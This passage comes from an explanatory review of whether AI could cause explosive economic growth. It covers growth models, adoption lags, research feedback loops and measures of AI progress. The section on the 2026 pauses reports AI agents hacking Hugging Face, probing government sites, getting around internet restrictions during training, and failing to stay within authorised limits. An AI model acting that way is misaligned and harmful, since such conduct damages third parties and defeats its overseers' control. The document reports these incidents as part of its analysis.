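| Information capital's share of all capital | rises towards 100% | rising slowly |
| Wages | grow faster and faster | up 2.0% a year in the 1990s, then 1.1% |

Only the two shares passed. Nordhaus then asked when they would reach the levels associated with a singularity, which he defined as economic growth of more than 20% a year. In his simulation, that happens when capital receives about 80% of income. If capital's share kept rising at its rate since 2000, it would reach that level in 2100, give or take 20 years. He says only that information capital's share would take more than a century. According to his figures, information equipment and intellectual property together rose from 4.6% of private capital in 1960 to 10.1% in 2012. If their share kept growing at that rate, it would reach 80% around 2150.

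The date of 2100 is uncertain because it depends on a trend only 13 years long, and Nordhaus admits that economists don't have a good explanation for the rise in capital's share. Some of that rise may come from housing, which has little to do with computers.

Nordhaus also considered whether bad measurement might be hiding a productivity boom, as Google's chief economist Hal Varian had claimed. Consumers' purchases of information technology come to about 2.5% of output. Nordhaus calculated that even if statisticians underestimated productivity growth for those products by 10% a year, growth in the whole economy would be only 0.025 percentage points a year too low. The correct figure is 0.25, since 10% of 2.5% is 0.25%. He also puts the value of free internet services at about $135 billion a year, but his stated assumptions give about $400 billion, which would add roughly 0.1 percentage points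 a year to growth since 1995. Together, the corrected figures would add about a third of a percentage point a year, which is enough to matter in a debate about slow productivity growth but far too little to indicate a singularity. Mismeasured prices also have little effect on the tests based on the shares of capital.

*Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, stresses that four of the six production tests went in the wrong direction. Those results are more damaging than a slow trend in the right direction would be, because the model predicts the direction of change long before growth takes off. A participant in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online discussion of the paper, replied that Nordhaus relies on a fairly small amount of short-term data and a very particular picture of technological change.

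The reply seems right. The tests are strong evidence against the idea that ordinary computers had been moving the economy towards a singularity since the 1960s. They are much weaker evidence about AI that can do whole jobs, because the elasticity they depend on reflects what machines could do at the time. A computer in 2012 could replace a filing clerk but not a lawyer. If a new kind of machine can replace both, the elasticity changes, and earlier trends would not have shown that change coming.

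### Has anyone repeated the tests?

Nordhaus published a revised version in 2021. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now follows the six indicators from that version and is the closest thing to a rerun. These leave out wages and the price of capital goods, which were on the 2015 list, and add a direct measure of how well capital can substitute for labour. It grades each indicator by fixed rules, so that nobody can decide afterwards what counts as a signal. It also warns that even if all six pointed towards a takeoff, that would not prove explosive growth is coming.

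Productivity has attracted more attention than any other indicator. Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics noted that output in information and communication technology rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment in the sector fell. He concluded that AI was already making a large contribution to productivity growth (Fortune, 2026).

CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* offers a less dramatic explanation for the recent rise in US productivity growth. Through 2025, US labour input grew about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly than in 2013 to 2019, while output grew at nearly the same pace. New technology could cause this, but so could firms cutting surplus hours they had kept through a downturn. Capital growth also slowed, whereas in Nordhaus's model capital should grow much faster than output as a singularity approaches.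 The recent figures therefore improve one of his indicators but don't support the mechanism behind it.

### The case for explosive growth

In a 2021 report, Davidson notes that output per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for 150 years, but that growth in world output accelerated enormously over the last 10,000 years. He argues that growth accelerated while labour, capital and technology were all "accumulable", meaning that higher output led to more of each, and that this ended when falling birth rates broke the link between output and labour. AI that could do everything people do would restore that link.

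This argument depends on AI replacing people across nearly the whole economy, including in physical work. Most of the rest follows from the equations above. If people remained essential for a large set of tasks, the supply of people would again limit the whole economy.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) adds two reasons why growth might jump. The AI workforce could expand very quickly, because building a computer takes far less time than raising and educating a child. And if automation happened over a few years, the economy would get all the gains in those years, even if growth later returned to normal.

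They then examine nine counterarguments, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the difficulty of getting AI systems to do what people want, and find that most are unlikely to be decisive. They consider explosive growth plausible if AI can broadly substitute for human labour, but they think high confidence is unwarranted. The open questions include how strict regulators will be, how quickly the economy can expand its supply of energy and other physical inputs, and how much superhuman abilities are worth.

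Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, turned a similar argument into a simulation called GATE (2025). In GATE, investment in chips and better algorithms lets developers train AI that can do a larger share of the economy's tasks, and the extra output funds more investment. The result depends on the assumption that any task can be automated with enough effective computing, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. GATE also assumes that investors foresee the returns and spend accordingly. If some tasks can't be automated with any amount of computing, the loop runs into the same limit as Davidson's.

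### The case for modest effects

Daron Acemoglu (2024), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, predicted that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. That is the total for the decade, not a yearly rate. He reached it by multiplying:

- AI can help with about 20% of the economy's tasks.
- Firms will find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of those within ten years, which makes 4.6% of all tasks.
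- AI will cut the total cost of doing each of those tasks by about 14%.

The product of 4.6% and 14.4% is 0.66%. Allowing for tasks where success is harder to judge, he lowered it to 0.53%.

The multiplication is sound for small changes, so the result depends almost entirely on the inputs. The 23% comes from early research on computer vision, and the savings come from early experiments in which people used AI assistants for writing and customer support. Systems that complete hours of programming on their own are already a different technology from the ones studied. But even if firms used AI for the full 20% of tasks, the gain at the same savings would be only 2.9% over the decade. A much larger result requires AI to do far more tasks, to do them far more cheaply, or to speed up research, which Acemoglu did not expect to matter much within ten years.

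In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) find that growth accelerates only slowly, even though their model includes the automation of both production and research. They first used American data to estimate how much past automation contributed to growth. Automation helped mainly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. They then used the model to project this process into the future.

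Growth in their model accelerates over the next 75 years, but output is only 4% higher by 2040 than it would otherwise be, and only 19% higher by 2060. They attribute the slow pace to "weak links", tasks that limit total output when people still have to do them. As in the model by Aghion and his co-authors, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1. Their projection also relies on the past pace of automation, which would be a poor guide if AI learned to do most remaining tasks within a few years.

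### Why the pace of automation decides so much

These forecasts differ mainly because they assume that machines take over different shares of tasks at different speeds. The formula for the limit on automated research also applies to a whole economy. With an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited machine work on a share of tasks can raise output by at most a factor of 1/(1 − share)², if displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. The table converts this limit into extra annual growth for transitions of different lengths.

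| Share of tasks machines take over | Highest possible output | Extra growth over 10 years | Extra growth over 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 times | 2% a year | 0.3% a year |
| 50% | 4 times | 15% a year | 1.9% a year |
| 90% | 100 times | 58% a year | 6.3% a year |

All of these figures assume weak links. Even so, automating 90% of tasks in a decade could produce temporary explosive growth by Davidson's definition, but would not if it were spread over 75 years. Acemoglu's figure of 4.6% of tasks would go above the top row of the table.

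The growth in the last column is still several times what Jones and Tonetti find, partly because the table is calculated as if machines could do unlimited work as soon as they take over a task. Real machines have to be built and powered, so the table shows upper limits. An economy short of electricity or factories would fall well below them.

None of these studies gives strong evidence about how fast AI will take over tasks. Acemoglu bases the pace on early adoption, Jones and Tonetti base it on the history of automation, and GATE derives it from computing power. The weak-links argument gives little reason to abandon the view that AI will do nearly all work within twenty years. Davidson's report is also weak evidence against the view that physical and personal work will resist automation for most of the century.

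### When software, hardware and the economy improve one another

Better software helps engineers design chips, better chips run more AI researchers, and a richer economy can pay for more of both. Most of these models omit such links because they treat research as a single activity. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the network of sectors and identifies two feedback loops: a technological loop, in which progress in each sector makes research in the others more productive, and an economic loop, in which higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

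A simplified example with two sectors shows why the combination matters. Suppose that r, the returns to research effort, is 0.9 for software and that AI does all the software research. With software alone, r is below the threshold of 1, so progress slows down.

Better chips add to this feedback loop because they run more AI researchers, just as better software does. On Bloom and colleagues' figures, r for chips is about 5. If AI contributes 5% of the research effort on chips, doubling AI research labour yields 0.25 extra doublings of chip quality (5% of 5). Adding this to the software return of 0.9 gives 1.15. Because the total exceeds 1, the combined loop accelerates, although neither part would do so alone. Using extra output to buy more chips would raise the total further.

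Davidson and colleagues find something similar in a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. In it, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to a singularity within six years. The 5% is much easier to believe than the full automation of software research, which the simulation takes as given. The six years don't include the time needed to reach full automation.

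The result changes how to interpret the estimates of r for software, several of which were close to 1. Even if r for software is below 1, the whole system can still accelerate if other sectors contribute even a little. The hardware loop is slower, however, because factories have to make the chips. By Ord's argument, any such minimum delay prevents output from becoming infinite in six years or at any other date, though it could still grow very fast.

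Tasks that only people can do also slow the network down. Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances quickly enough. Tadepalli found the same condition for AI research alone. It is harder to meet across the whole economy, because the remaining work includes building the factories and power stations that the machines need.

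## Social friction: adoption, institutions and deliberate slowing

Economic models of automation usually assume that firms install a machine as soon as it does a job more cheaply than a person. In practice, a new technology takes years to spread, and organisations often have to change how they work before they gain much from it. If a technology changes people's lives too quickly, they may also resist it through protest or law, or a company may itself decide to stop.

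### Moving the date or ending the acceleration

In the feedback equation dA/dt = kA^p, with p = 1.5, k = 0.1 and a starting level of 1, A reaches infinity at year 20. How friction affects that date depends on whether it acts inside or outside the feedback loop.

Slow adoption doesn't change the growth equation if researchers use the newest technology themselves, even if everyone else gets each advance 15 years late. But if research depends on outside adoption, for instance because sales fund it, slow adoption lowers k. Halving k moves the singularity from year 20 to year 40 without changing the exponent.

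Having to reorganise once would also only delay a singularity. But if every new generation of technology needs its own reorganisation before it can help produce the next, each round has a minimum length. By Ord's argument, there is then no singularity, although growth can still be faster than exponential.

Resistance can lower the exponent, because it may increase with the speed of change. Let v be the speed at which A rises, and suppose that

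v(1 + v) = 0.1A^1.5

The resistance hardly matters while v is small. At a speed of 1 a year it halves the pace, and at high speeds the effective exponent falls from 1.5 to 0.75. A then reaches only about 11 by year 20. The first doubling takes 6.7 years and the fastest take 5.2, after which doublings take longer again.

This result depends on people reacting to the amount of change each year. If they react to the percentage growth rate, the same kind of resistance lowers the exponent only to 1.25, and the singularity still happens, though later. A fixed ceiling on the growth rate would make growth exponential. Nobody has measured which of these reactions is closest to real behaviour.

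### How long did earlier technologies take?

The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam raised British productivity later and less than historians had believed. The IMF (2025) reports that the gains came only after 1830, about sixty years after James Watt patented his engine. At first, the industries that used steam were too small to affect the whole economy, and owners had to move workers into factories to get the full benefit.

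According to the economic historian Paul David, electricity took nearly forty years to show up in productivity statistics after Thomas Edison's first central power station opened in 1882. Factory owners who electrified saw little improvement until they redesigned their buildings around production lines. They also had to hire and train people differently, because workers in the new factories made more decisions. Charles Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), similarly counts about fifty years from Edison's experiments to an electrified economy. He adds that many inventions of the past 150 years also automated part of the work of producing ideas, through better scientific instruments, yet growth in the richest countries stayed fairly steady.

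LePoire cites a delay of about ten years for personal computers. The lags seem to be shrinking, from sixty years to forty to ten, but the trend depends on where one starts counting, since steam engines had pumped water out of mines for decades before Watt. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) offers better evidence, covering 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer technologies faster than older ones.

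Productivity may even fall at first, because firms spend money on training and new procedures, which statisticians mostly count as costs, before the benefits arrive. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this the productivity J-curve. In *AI normal technology* (2025), Irving Wladawsky-Berger expects AI to need considerable further innovation, investment and regulation before it spreads widely in robotics, self-driving cars and health care.

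### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, as electricity did. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) divides the process into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people and firms adopt the products, and society then adapts its organisations, laws and habits. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gives each stage its own measure: benchmarks for methods, trials with professionals for products, surveys for adoption and economic indicators for the last stage. Because benchmarks measure only the first stage, a jump in scores is weak evidence about the economy.

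Safety concerns slow the later stages most. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or insurance risk. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. A more complex model, built by the software company Epic to detect sepsis, did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which a doctor would do only after suspecting the infection.

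Some products can improve only through use. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars have needed more than two decades of road tests, because a mistake on the road can kill someone. Much of a firm's knowledge is also unwritten, so developers may have to learn it separately in each industry, or even each firm.

Some of the obstacles would remain even if AI improved. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor point to air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though everyone can see the harm from the delay. *Heretical thoughts on AI* summarises the economist Eli Dourado's similar view that regulation holds back growth in housing, energy and transport more than technology does. American estate agents kept their power despite the internet, which he had once expected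 to break it.

Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* gives two reasons why AI might spread faster than electricity. Factory owners had to rearrange their plants around the electric motor, but a capable enough AI system might adapt to the job as it already exists. Start-ups or lightly regulated countries could also adopt AI first and force their competitors to follow, as Uber did with taxi companies. Both reasons seem plausible for office work but much less so for building power stations.

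### Fast chatbots and slower firms

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment, when a company makes a product available, from diffusion, which depends on how much people use it and for what. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but they object that this figure counts curious people trying a free product, and that the total had apparently only doubled a year later. They also note that almost a year after ChatGPT got "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose them on a given day.

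But growth picked up again. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) counted about 700 million weekly users by July 2025, roughly a tenth of the world's adults. These users sent 18 billion messages a week, about 26 each, and more than 70% of the messages had nothing to do with work. So chatbots spread extremely fast, but most people used them lightly.

Surveys show that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024. But Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate that it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours, with a corresponding rise in labour productivity of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points.

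Firms have adopted AI more slowly than consumers. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) reports that the share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on a large, regular Census Bureau survey whose question wording stayed the same. If the share followed an S-curve up to 100% at that pace, half of all firms would use AI after a little over three more years and 90% after about nine. Two rounded figures can't support a precise forecast, but they suggest that widespread adoption would take years, rather than months or half a century. The survey counts a firm as a user however little it uses AI.

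Using AI more doesn't always lead to more output. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang that compared AI's effect at successive stages of software development. AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads. By Amdahl's law, making coding 2.8 times as fast would produce 30% more releases if coding were about 36% of the work. The rest might be deciding what to build, testing it and fixing what breaks. Developers may also be writing more code that isn't needed.

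In *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were extending AI agents across their business, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Managers reported these figures themselves, and profit can miss gains that competition passes on to customers.

Either the J-curve or a lasting bottleneck could explain all of these results. Under the J-curve, the gains are only delayed, and releases and profits should catch up over the next few years as firms reorganise. But if people still have to test and approve everything, further increases in coding speed will add less and less. The studies are too recent to show which explanation is right.

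### Does society regulate itself?

Modis claims that society brings runaway trends under control, mostly without anyone planning it. His first example is deaths in American car accidents, which rose exponentially until the mid-1920s and then stayed near 24 a year per 100,000 people for over sixty years, even as the number of cars kept growing. He suggests that people protested when the death rate peaked and relaxed when it was low. In his account, Ralph Nader's safety campaign of the 1960s was a reaction to one such peak, and someone else would have led it if Nader hadn't.

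The death rate fell after 1980 and was down to about 12 by 2023. Safer cars, seat-belt laws and campaigns against drink-driving explain the fall better than Modis's account, which is that people flew instead of driving, because Americans drove about 50% farther per person in 2019 than in 1980. Deliberate policy could therefore halve the supposed natural level.

His forecast for AIDS was more successful. He fitted an S-curve to American data up to 1988 and predicted that the disease would level off at 2.3% of all deaths, which it roughly did by 1995. He credits a subconscious collective concern, which he says limited the disease even without effective drugs. Such concern evidently didn't limit it everywhere, because in several southern African countries more than a fifth of adults had HIV by the early 2000s. In the United States, deaths fell sharply once better drugs arrived.

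Modis's most relevant example is nuclear power. In the 1970s its share of world energy grew much faster than the shares of coal, oil and gas had at the same stage, and environmentalists then helped slow it down. Modis compares them to puppets of deeper forces that were correcting an excessive growth rate. He expected their opposition to weaken and nuclear power to return to a normal growth path. Instead, its share of world electricity has fallen from about 17% in the mid-1990s to about 9%. His theory is hard to disprove, since both protest and the end of protest would fit it, but the case shows that public opposition can hold back a technology with powerful backers for decades.

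He also cites falling birth rates, which slowed population growth, and he thinks laws such as China's birth controls played only a small part. Nobody wants more car deaths or AIDS, but people pay for better AI, so any reaction is more likely to be against its side effects.

In 1996 Harold Linstone, who edited the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, asked whether technological progress was too fast or the social response too slow. LePoire, who recalls the question, thinks technology has been outpacing society and leaving problems unsolved. The answer affects whether to speed up institutions or slow down technology. Chan and colleagues recommend preparing to do both, but they point out that some responses can't speed up much. For example, AI could help design viruses and vaccines equally quickly, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and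 give it to each person.

### The pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI companies began to slow their own work. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July. The company then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

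OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in a training run got around internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The company said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) connects the pause to earlier incidents and adds that OpenAI would resume only once it was confident in new safeguards. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

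In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on pace, and global cooperation. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Altman agreed and promised to accept evaluators too. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed a model over safety.

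Governments did little to slow the companies. President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). He and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes it as voluntary and legally unenforceable. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the European Union had already postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor had cited that act as an example of how regulation limits the speed of AI.

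The pauses provided real but weak negative feedback. Two weeks is about a tenth of the 4.5 months that software takes to double in Chan and colleagues' estimate, and OpenAI didn't stop all research during the August pause. Rivals also carried on. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay, according to Reuters' *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). Companies did stop, at some disadvantage to themselves, so Vinge's prediction that competition would defeat any attempt to hold back was too strong, but competition seems to have kept most of the pauses short.

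A single pause only delays the acceleration, but pauses that recur with each advance could end it. In Chan and colleagues' timetable, software doubles nine times in 17 months and ends up improving ten times as fast as today. If a two-month stop followed every doubling, the nine doublings would take about 35 months, and progress could never exceed 2.25 times today's pace. OpenAI's pause in September was broader than the one in August and had no fixed end. A strengthening feedback would look like this at first, but the comparison covers only two events at one company.

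A company also loses more ground by pausing when progress is faster. At ten times today's pace, a two-week pause would forfeit as much progress as a twenty-week pause does now. A rival that kept going would gain that much ground, so companies might be least willing to pause when a pause would matter most.

### A laboratory needs no customers

The main reply to all arguments from slow adoption is that the research loop can run inside a single company. Chan and colleagues note that AI companies use their new systems internally first. Hospitals and builders could still be learning to use last year's models while a laboratory developed several new generations.

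Adoption inside laboratories has been fast. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI wrote more than 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. These are the company's own figures, and the study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang gives reason not to treat code as output. Still, Anthropic went from almost no AI-written code to a large majority in 16 months, while the share of American firms using AI at all rose by four percentage points in eight months.

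Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI's benefits and risks come from using it, so the speed of development matters less. The Hugging Face attack is a counterexample for risks, because OpenAI's agents harmed another company during an internal test, before any customer had adopted them. Their argument is stronger for economic benefits. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman AI might not speed up technological progress much, because people would still have to run experiments, build supply chains and comply with regulations.

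In their newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor add that better design can't remove the external limits on building and deploying powerful AI, so they don't expect self-improvement to lead to superintelligence. They concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Second Thoughts traces the disagreement to whether AI can learn what it needs in a laboratory. A system that becomes superhuman at programming might also have general skills that let it learn other work quickly. If it doesn't, each advance has to wait for experience from real use, as with self-driving cars, so slow adoption also slows self-improvement.

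A loop that needs no customers still needs chips, power, money and permission. A software intelligence explosion by definition runs on existing chips in data centres that already have electricity. Local opposition to new sites or a long wait for a grid connection would therefore do little to stop it within 17 months, but either could seriously slow the hardware loop. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts the largest operating site at about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Few places can approve and supply another site of that size quickly.

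The need for money makes laboratories more dependent on the outside world, but the effect is delayed. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). OpenAI's annualised revenue was over $40 billion in August, according to The Business Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (2026). Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to the single source behind Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). The four companies' spending covers much more than these two laboratories, but by investing on that scale they are assuming that customers will buy far more AI than they do now.

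Modis expected people to stop wanting more computing power, as drivers stopped wanting faster cars. That hasn't happened yet. If it did, or if firms kept reporting no effect on profits, investors would probably fund fewer new chips. A laboratory could still run its existing chips for a year or two, though it couldn't rent customers the ones it was using for research.

Permission is different because someone can withdraw it in a day, as OpenAI did with its own training runs. A government could do the same only if it knew what was happening, and Chan and colleagues warn that a company could automate much of its research without outsiders noticing. They suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report on this automation and to submit systems to outside evaluation before using them internally. Governments could also consider limiting how much AI capabilities may increase in a given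 period, they suggest. A limit set at a fixed percentage a year would cap growth, turning a singular curve into an exponential.

Such a limit would have to cover every leading developer, in more than one country, and inspectors would need a way to measure capabilities and check compliance. Chan and colleagues therefore call for work on verification tools. They also warn that a government could misuse badly written rules to hold back every company except one it favours.

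## Can an acceleration be recognised, and what do forecasts and data show?

Enforcing a speed limit on AI progress, or warning that an explosion has begun, requires measuring how fast AI is improving. On a logarithmic chart, steady exponential growth is a straight line, a single step up to a faster rate is a line with one bend, and continuing acceleration is a curve that keeps getting steeper. A feedback loop strong enough for an explosion would produce the curve, but the curve's first few points look much like a bend.

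Even a clear acceleration in the data wouldn't show what caused it. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining only if it would continue without any growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers and chips. But these inputs keep growing. They cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity is rising about 3.3-fold a year, so faster progress might only mean that companies had spent more.

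### Linear on one scale, exponential on another

The most widely quoted measure is METR's time horizon. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, explain the statistics behind it. METR has 228 software tasks, each with an estimate of how long a skilled person needs, and it runs every major AI system on them several times. For each system it then fits the curve

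log(p/(1 − p)) = a − b log₂ t

Here p is the chance that the system completes a task that takes a person time t, a is the system's ability, and b measures how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half. The left-hand side is then zero, so the horizon is 2^(a/b).

If b is the same for every system and a rises by a fixed amount each year, the horizon doubles at regular intervals. The same systems would then show linear growth on a chart of ability and exponential growth on a chart of horizons. Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, has the same ambiguity. The best score has recently risen linearly, by about 14 points a year. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as e raised to the power of the index, and by that definition it grows about 1.2-million-fold a year. Ord finds very little agreement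 among researchers about which scale is the natural one, or whether one exists.

Nguyen and Fithian checked METR's assumption that each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. They replaced the logarithm of task length with a flexible curve and found that it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI than a 2-minute one. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. AI systems passed through the flat stretch between 2023 and early 2025, and their horizons have kept doubling since, even though each doubling now adds more difficulty. If the flat stretch is real, progress measured by difficulty has sped up more than METR's chart shows.

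A horizon can also become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. Ord notes that a perfectly reliable system would have an infinite horizon, just as it would have an infinite average number of tasks per failure. But a system needn't be perfectly reliable. If longer tasks stopped being harder, b in the formula would be zero, and a system that completed 60% of tasks of every length would have no finite 50% horizon. Ord adds that a system with an infinite horizon might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, because METR's tasks don't test for them.

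Ordinary benchmark scores can't show whether growth is exponential, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. METR invented the time horizon partly for this reason, according to *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026). In METR's original study, an exponential fitted the horizons very closely (R² = 0.98) and substantially better than a straight line or a hyperbola. So the data available in early 2025 didn't support singular growth.

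### How soon could an observer tell?

Chance would make an acceleration harder to recognise even if everyone agreed on a scale and the inputs stayed fixed. In the smooth equations, an explosion has a single date. Li and colleagues replace smooth progress with separate improvements that arrive at random. Each improvement multiplies capability A by 1 + h, and the average wait for the next one is proportional to 1/A^0.39. The exponent and the starting pace of one doubling every 4.5 months both come from the central estimates of Chan and colleagues.

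An explosion is still certain in this model if r is above 1, but the model now gives a probability distribution for its date. If each improvement adds 10% to capability, the explosion comes 17 months after full automation on average, with a 90% chance that it falls between 13 and 21 months. If each improvement doubles capability, the average is 19 months and the 90% range is 10 to 32 months. The date is less predictable when progress comes in a few large steps because random delays average out less than they do over many small steps.

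As the date approaches, the forecast's uncertainty shrinks in absolute terms but stays the same as a fraction of the time left. This is because what remains after each improvement is a faster copy of the whole process, with the same spread relative to its length. When improvements come in doublings, the standard deviation of the remaining time is always 37% of its average, which is seven months when 19 remain and a month and a half when four remain.

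This is a problem for anyone who needs time to prepare. Suppose a government takes 12 months to put safeguards in place and wants a 95% chance of finishing before the explosion. Li and colleagues calculate that it has to start while the next doubling is still expected to take at least 5.6 months. Their example begins with doublings of 4.5 months, so the government would already be too late to have that 95% chance when AI took over the research.

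They also work out how many improvements an observer has to see before distinguishing acceleration from steady exponential growth. Random waits can easily mislead. If progress is steady, three successive waits still have a one-in-six chance of each being shorter than the one before. In their test, the observer watches n improvements, decides once, and accepts at most a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing a real acceleration. Under acceleration, each improvement raises the logarithm of the arrival rate by

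ℓ = 0.39 × log(1 + h)

For small ℓ, the number of improvements needed is approximately

n = (12z²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3)

where z is 1.645 for a 5% error. The power of two thirds arises because the evidence from n improvements adds up to roughly ℓ²n³, which has to reach a fixed level.

For improvements of 10%, ℓ is 0.0372. The first factor is then 3.19 and the second 8.98, so n is about 29. By then, capability is about 16 times its starting value. The exact value of n, given in the table, is 30.

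| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Capability by then | Average months gone | Average months left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 3.6 times | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 30 | 17 times | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| 100% | 9 | 512 times | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| 900% | 5 | 100,000 times | 24.9 | 0.3 |

The observer can recognise an explosion with more than half the time left if progress consists of many small improvements. But if it comes in doublings, progress is already more than ten times its starting speed by the time the test is conclusive.

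Real observers would do worse, because the test assumes they know the starting pace and how strong any acceleration would be. Li and colleagues expect an observer who doesn't know the starting pace to need about 1.6 times as many improvements, though they haven't proved it. At 10% each, that would be about 46 improvements, with roughly three months left.

The test also assumes that the observer sees every improvement as it happens, but outsiders see only papers and product releases. On 6 October 2026, for example, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an internal model. A day later it withdrew three because of a sign error. The manuscripts formed 372 groups of related results, so even someone with the full list would have to decide what counts as one idea.

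Uncertainty about r affects the wait for an explosion more than chance does. Li and colleagues took a published range for r of 0.73 to 2.09 and chose a distribution to match it, which gives a 74% chance that r is above 1. If it is, the median wait in the smooth model is 17 months, but there is a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. An explosion is certain whenever r is above 1, but values barely above 1 lead to such long waits that the average wait is infinite. They present all these numbers as illustrations of the mathematics, not as forecasts.

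### The acceleration built into *AI 2027*

Forecasters can assume an acceleration even when they can't detect one in the data. *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, describes a company whose AI becomes a superhuman coder in March 2027 and leads to superintelligence by the end of that year. One of the models behind these dates extrapolated METR's time horizons to the length needed for a superhuman coder. It assigned a 40 to 45% probability to super-exponential growth, in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before, and most of the remaining probability to ordinary exponential growth.

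The forecasters had several reasons for this assumption. People can work on projects of almost any length, so an AI that matched them would have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. A system that can handle month-long projects might need few new skills to handle two-month ones. And horizons had grown faster since 2024 than before.

The assumption greatly affects the dates. If every doubling takes 10% less time than the last, all the doublings together take ten times as long as the first. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting length. The table shows how long two hypothetical systems would take to reach a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a working year.

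| Starting horizon | Each doubling 10% shorter | Constant doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 31 months | 49 months |
| 1 second | 41 months | 103 months |

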